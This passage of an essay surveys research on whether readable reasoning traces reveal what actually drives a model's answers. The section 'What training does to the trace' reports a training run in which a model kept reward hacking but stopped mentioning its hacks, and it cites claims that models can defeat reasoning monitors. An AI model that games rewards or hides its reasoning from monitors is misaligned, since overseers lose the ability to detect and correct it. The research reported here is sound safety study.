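A reader who understands every line of a trace may still not know which lines led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, investigated this by restarting models partway through their own traces. They cut a trace after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's advantage is

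A = Q − V,

where V is the probability of reaching that answer from just before the step, and Q is the probability from just after it. A step is consequential if it changes the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

One step in a geometry trace raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. A later step raised the possibility that point A was in the wrong place, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a sign error. Du and colleagues point out that the two steps look equally important on the page.

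Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Most of the traces came from small Qwen3 models answering mathematics problems. For the smallest model with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. The 50 restarts give only an estimate of each step's advantage, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the labels. Du and colleagues therefore estimated the highest achievable score. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about a ninth of it.

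Training judges for the task helped much more on traces with wrong answers than on traces with right ones. The trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps they picked were consequential, which was close to the best achievable. In traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% were consequential, although about 72% was achievable. The wrong answers may have been easier because the model often made them up in the last step, which is an obvious place to look.

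These results matter more for explaining a model's behaviour than for checking its argument. In the shopping sum from the first section, almost any model would calculate the change as $23 whether or not it had worked out the price of the notebooks first. That step has an advantage near zero, but the total depends on it, so a verifier has to check it. Du and colleagues make a similar point about steps that evaluate part of a logical expression.

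A high probability of success at the start of a trace also doesn't show that the model already has the answer, because each restart includes all the reasoning still to come. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the right answer at every point in 61% of its traces, compared with 24% with reasoning mode off. Du and colleagues conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but a model that reliably solved them by writing out its reasoning would give the same result.

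### Readable traces that mislead

Another experiment by Du and colleagues is better evidence that a readable trace can hide what decided the answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, and asked for its verdict with and without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The hint raised the share of verdicts in the author's favor from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. So in most traces with the hint, the model argued at length for a verdict it was almost certain to give anyway.

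A clear explanation doesn't necessarily help people either. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems with a model's answers. Some saw only the answer, some saw the full trace before the answer, and some saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. People who saw the summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer.

### What training does to the trace

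Training can make a trace less useful to a monitor without making it harder to read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that just returns the outputs a test expects.

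Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the two increases together raised the number that went unmentioned from 112 to about 459. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

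According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. thezvi writes that Argon's traces are readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

A legibility score would probably miss the change in Google's run, since a trace can be perfectly clear without mentioning a hack. A coverage score might detect it if the rater noticed that the reasoning didn't account for the solution. But Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers, so a hacked solution would be scored only if the grader had marked it correct.

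The prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for right answers shows the opposite problem, since its text became unreadable while its answers stayed correct. Rewarding right answers doesn't always have this effect, as developers trained DeepSeek-R1 largely that way and its traces still scored 99.2% for legibility. The prover's writing deteriorated gradually, so a developer who tests only the finished model could miss when the decline began.

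### Three traces compared

The memory count described in the section on measuring proof space depends only on which steps use which other steps. Three short examples show how much it can differ from the other measures.

The long but orderly trace adds up a receipt with 100 kinds of item in 199 steps, doing one multiplication at a time and keeping a running total. The short but dense trace covers the same receipt in five lines, giving a subtotal for each quarter of the items without showing the working, and then the total. The clear but unfaithful trace is the first section's example of a model that remembers 16/64 = 1/4 but writes out a division. Its three steps here are 16 ÷ 16 = 1, 64 ÷ 16 = 4, and so the answer is 1/4.

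The memory figures below are exact, using the counting rule of Lindsay and colleagues. The other entries are predictions.

| | Long, orderly | Short, dense | Clear, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility score | high | high | high |
| Coverage score | high | low | high |
| Transfer to a small model | about 10% | about 20% | near 100% |
| Person with 45 seconds | runs out of time | can't redo the subtotals | can check it |
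| Consequential steps | probably none | probably the subtotals | none |
| Peak memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cumulative cost | 298 | 11 | 4 |

The transfer figures assume that the small model can handle ten more items before it makes a mistake. It can then finish the long trace only if it starts in the last tenth of the steps. It can finish the dense trace once it has all four subtotals, which come in the first four of the five lines, or 80% of the trace. The dense trace therefore scores higher, even though it leaves out nearly all the working. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces usually transferred better, so this example is not typical, but it shows that a high transfer score doesn't guarantee that a reader can check the trace.

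The two memory measures disagree as well. The orderly trace has the lower peak, but its cumulative total is 27 times higher because it has more steps. Averaged per step, the orderly trace is lower again, with 1.5 results in memory against 2.2 for the dense one. None of these numbers includes the hundred multiplications that a reader of the dense trace would have to redo. In the table, only the coverage score is designed to measure that missing work directly.

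The unfaithful trace does well on every measure of readability and on the memory count. It has no consequential steps, but the long trace probably has none either, even though the model really did work out that total step by step. If a model gets each of the 199 steps right 99.5% of the time, it starts with about a 37% chance of reaching the right total, and no single step raises that chance by more than half a percentage point. A lack of consequential steps therefore doesn't show that an answer came from memory.
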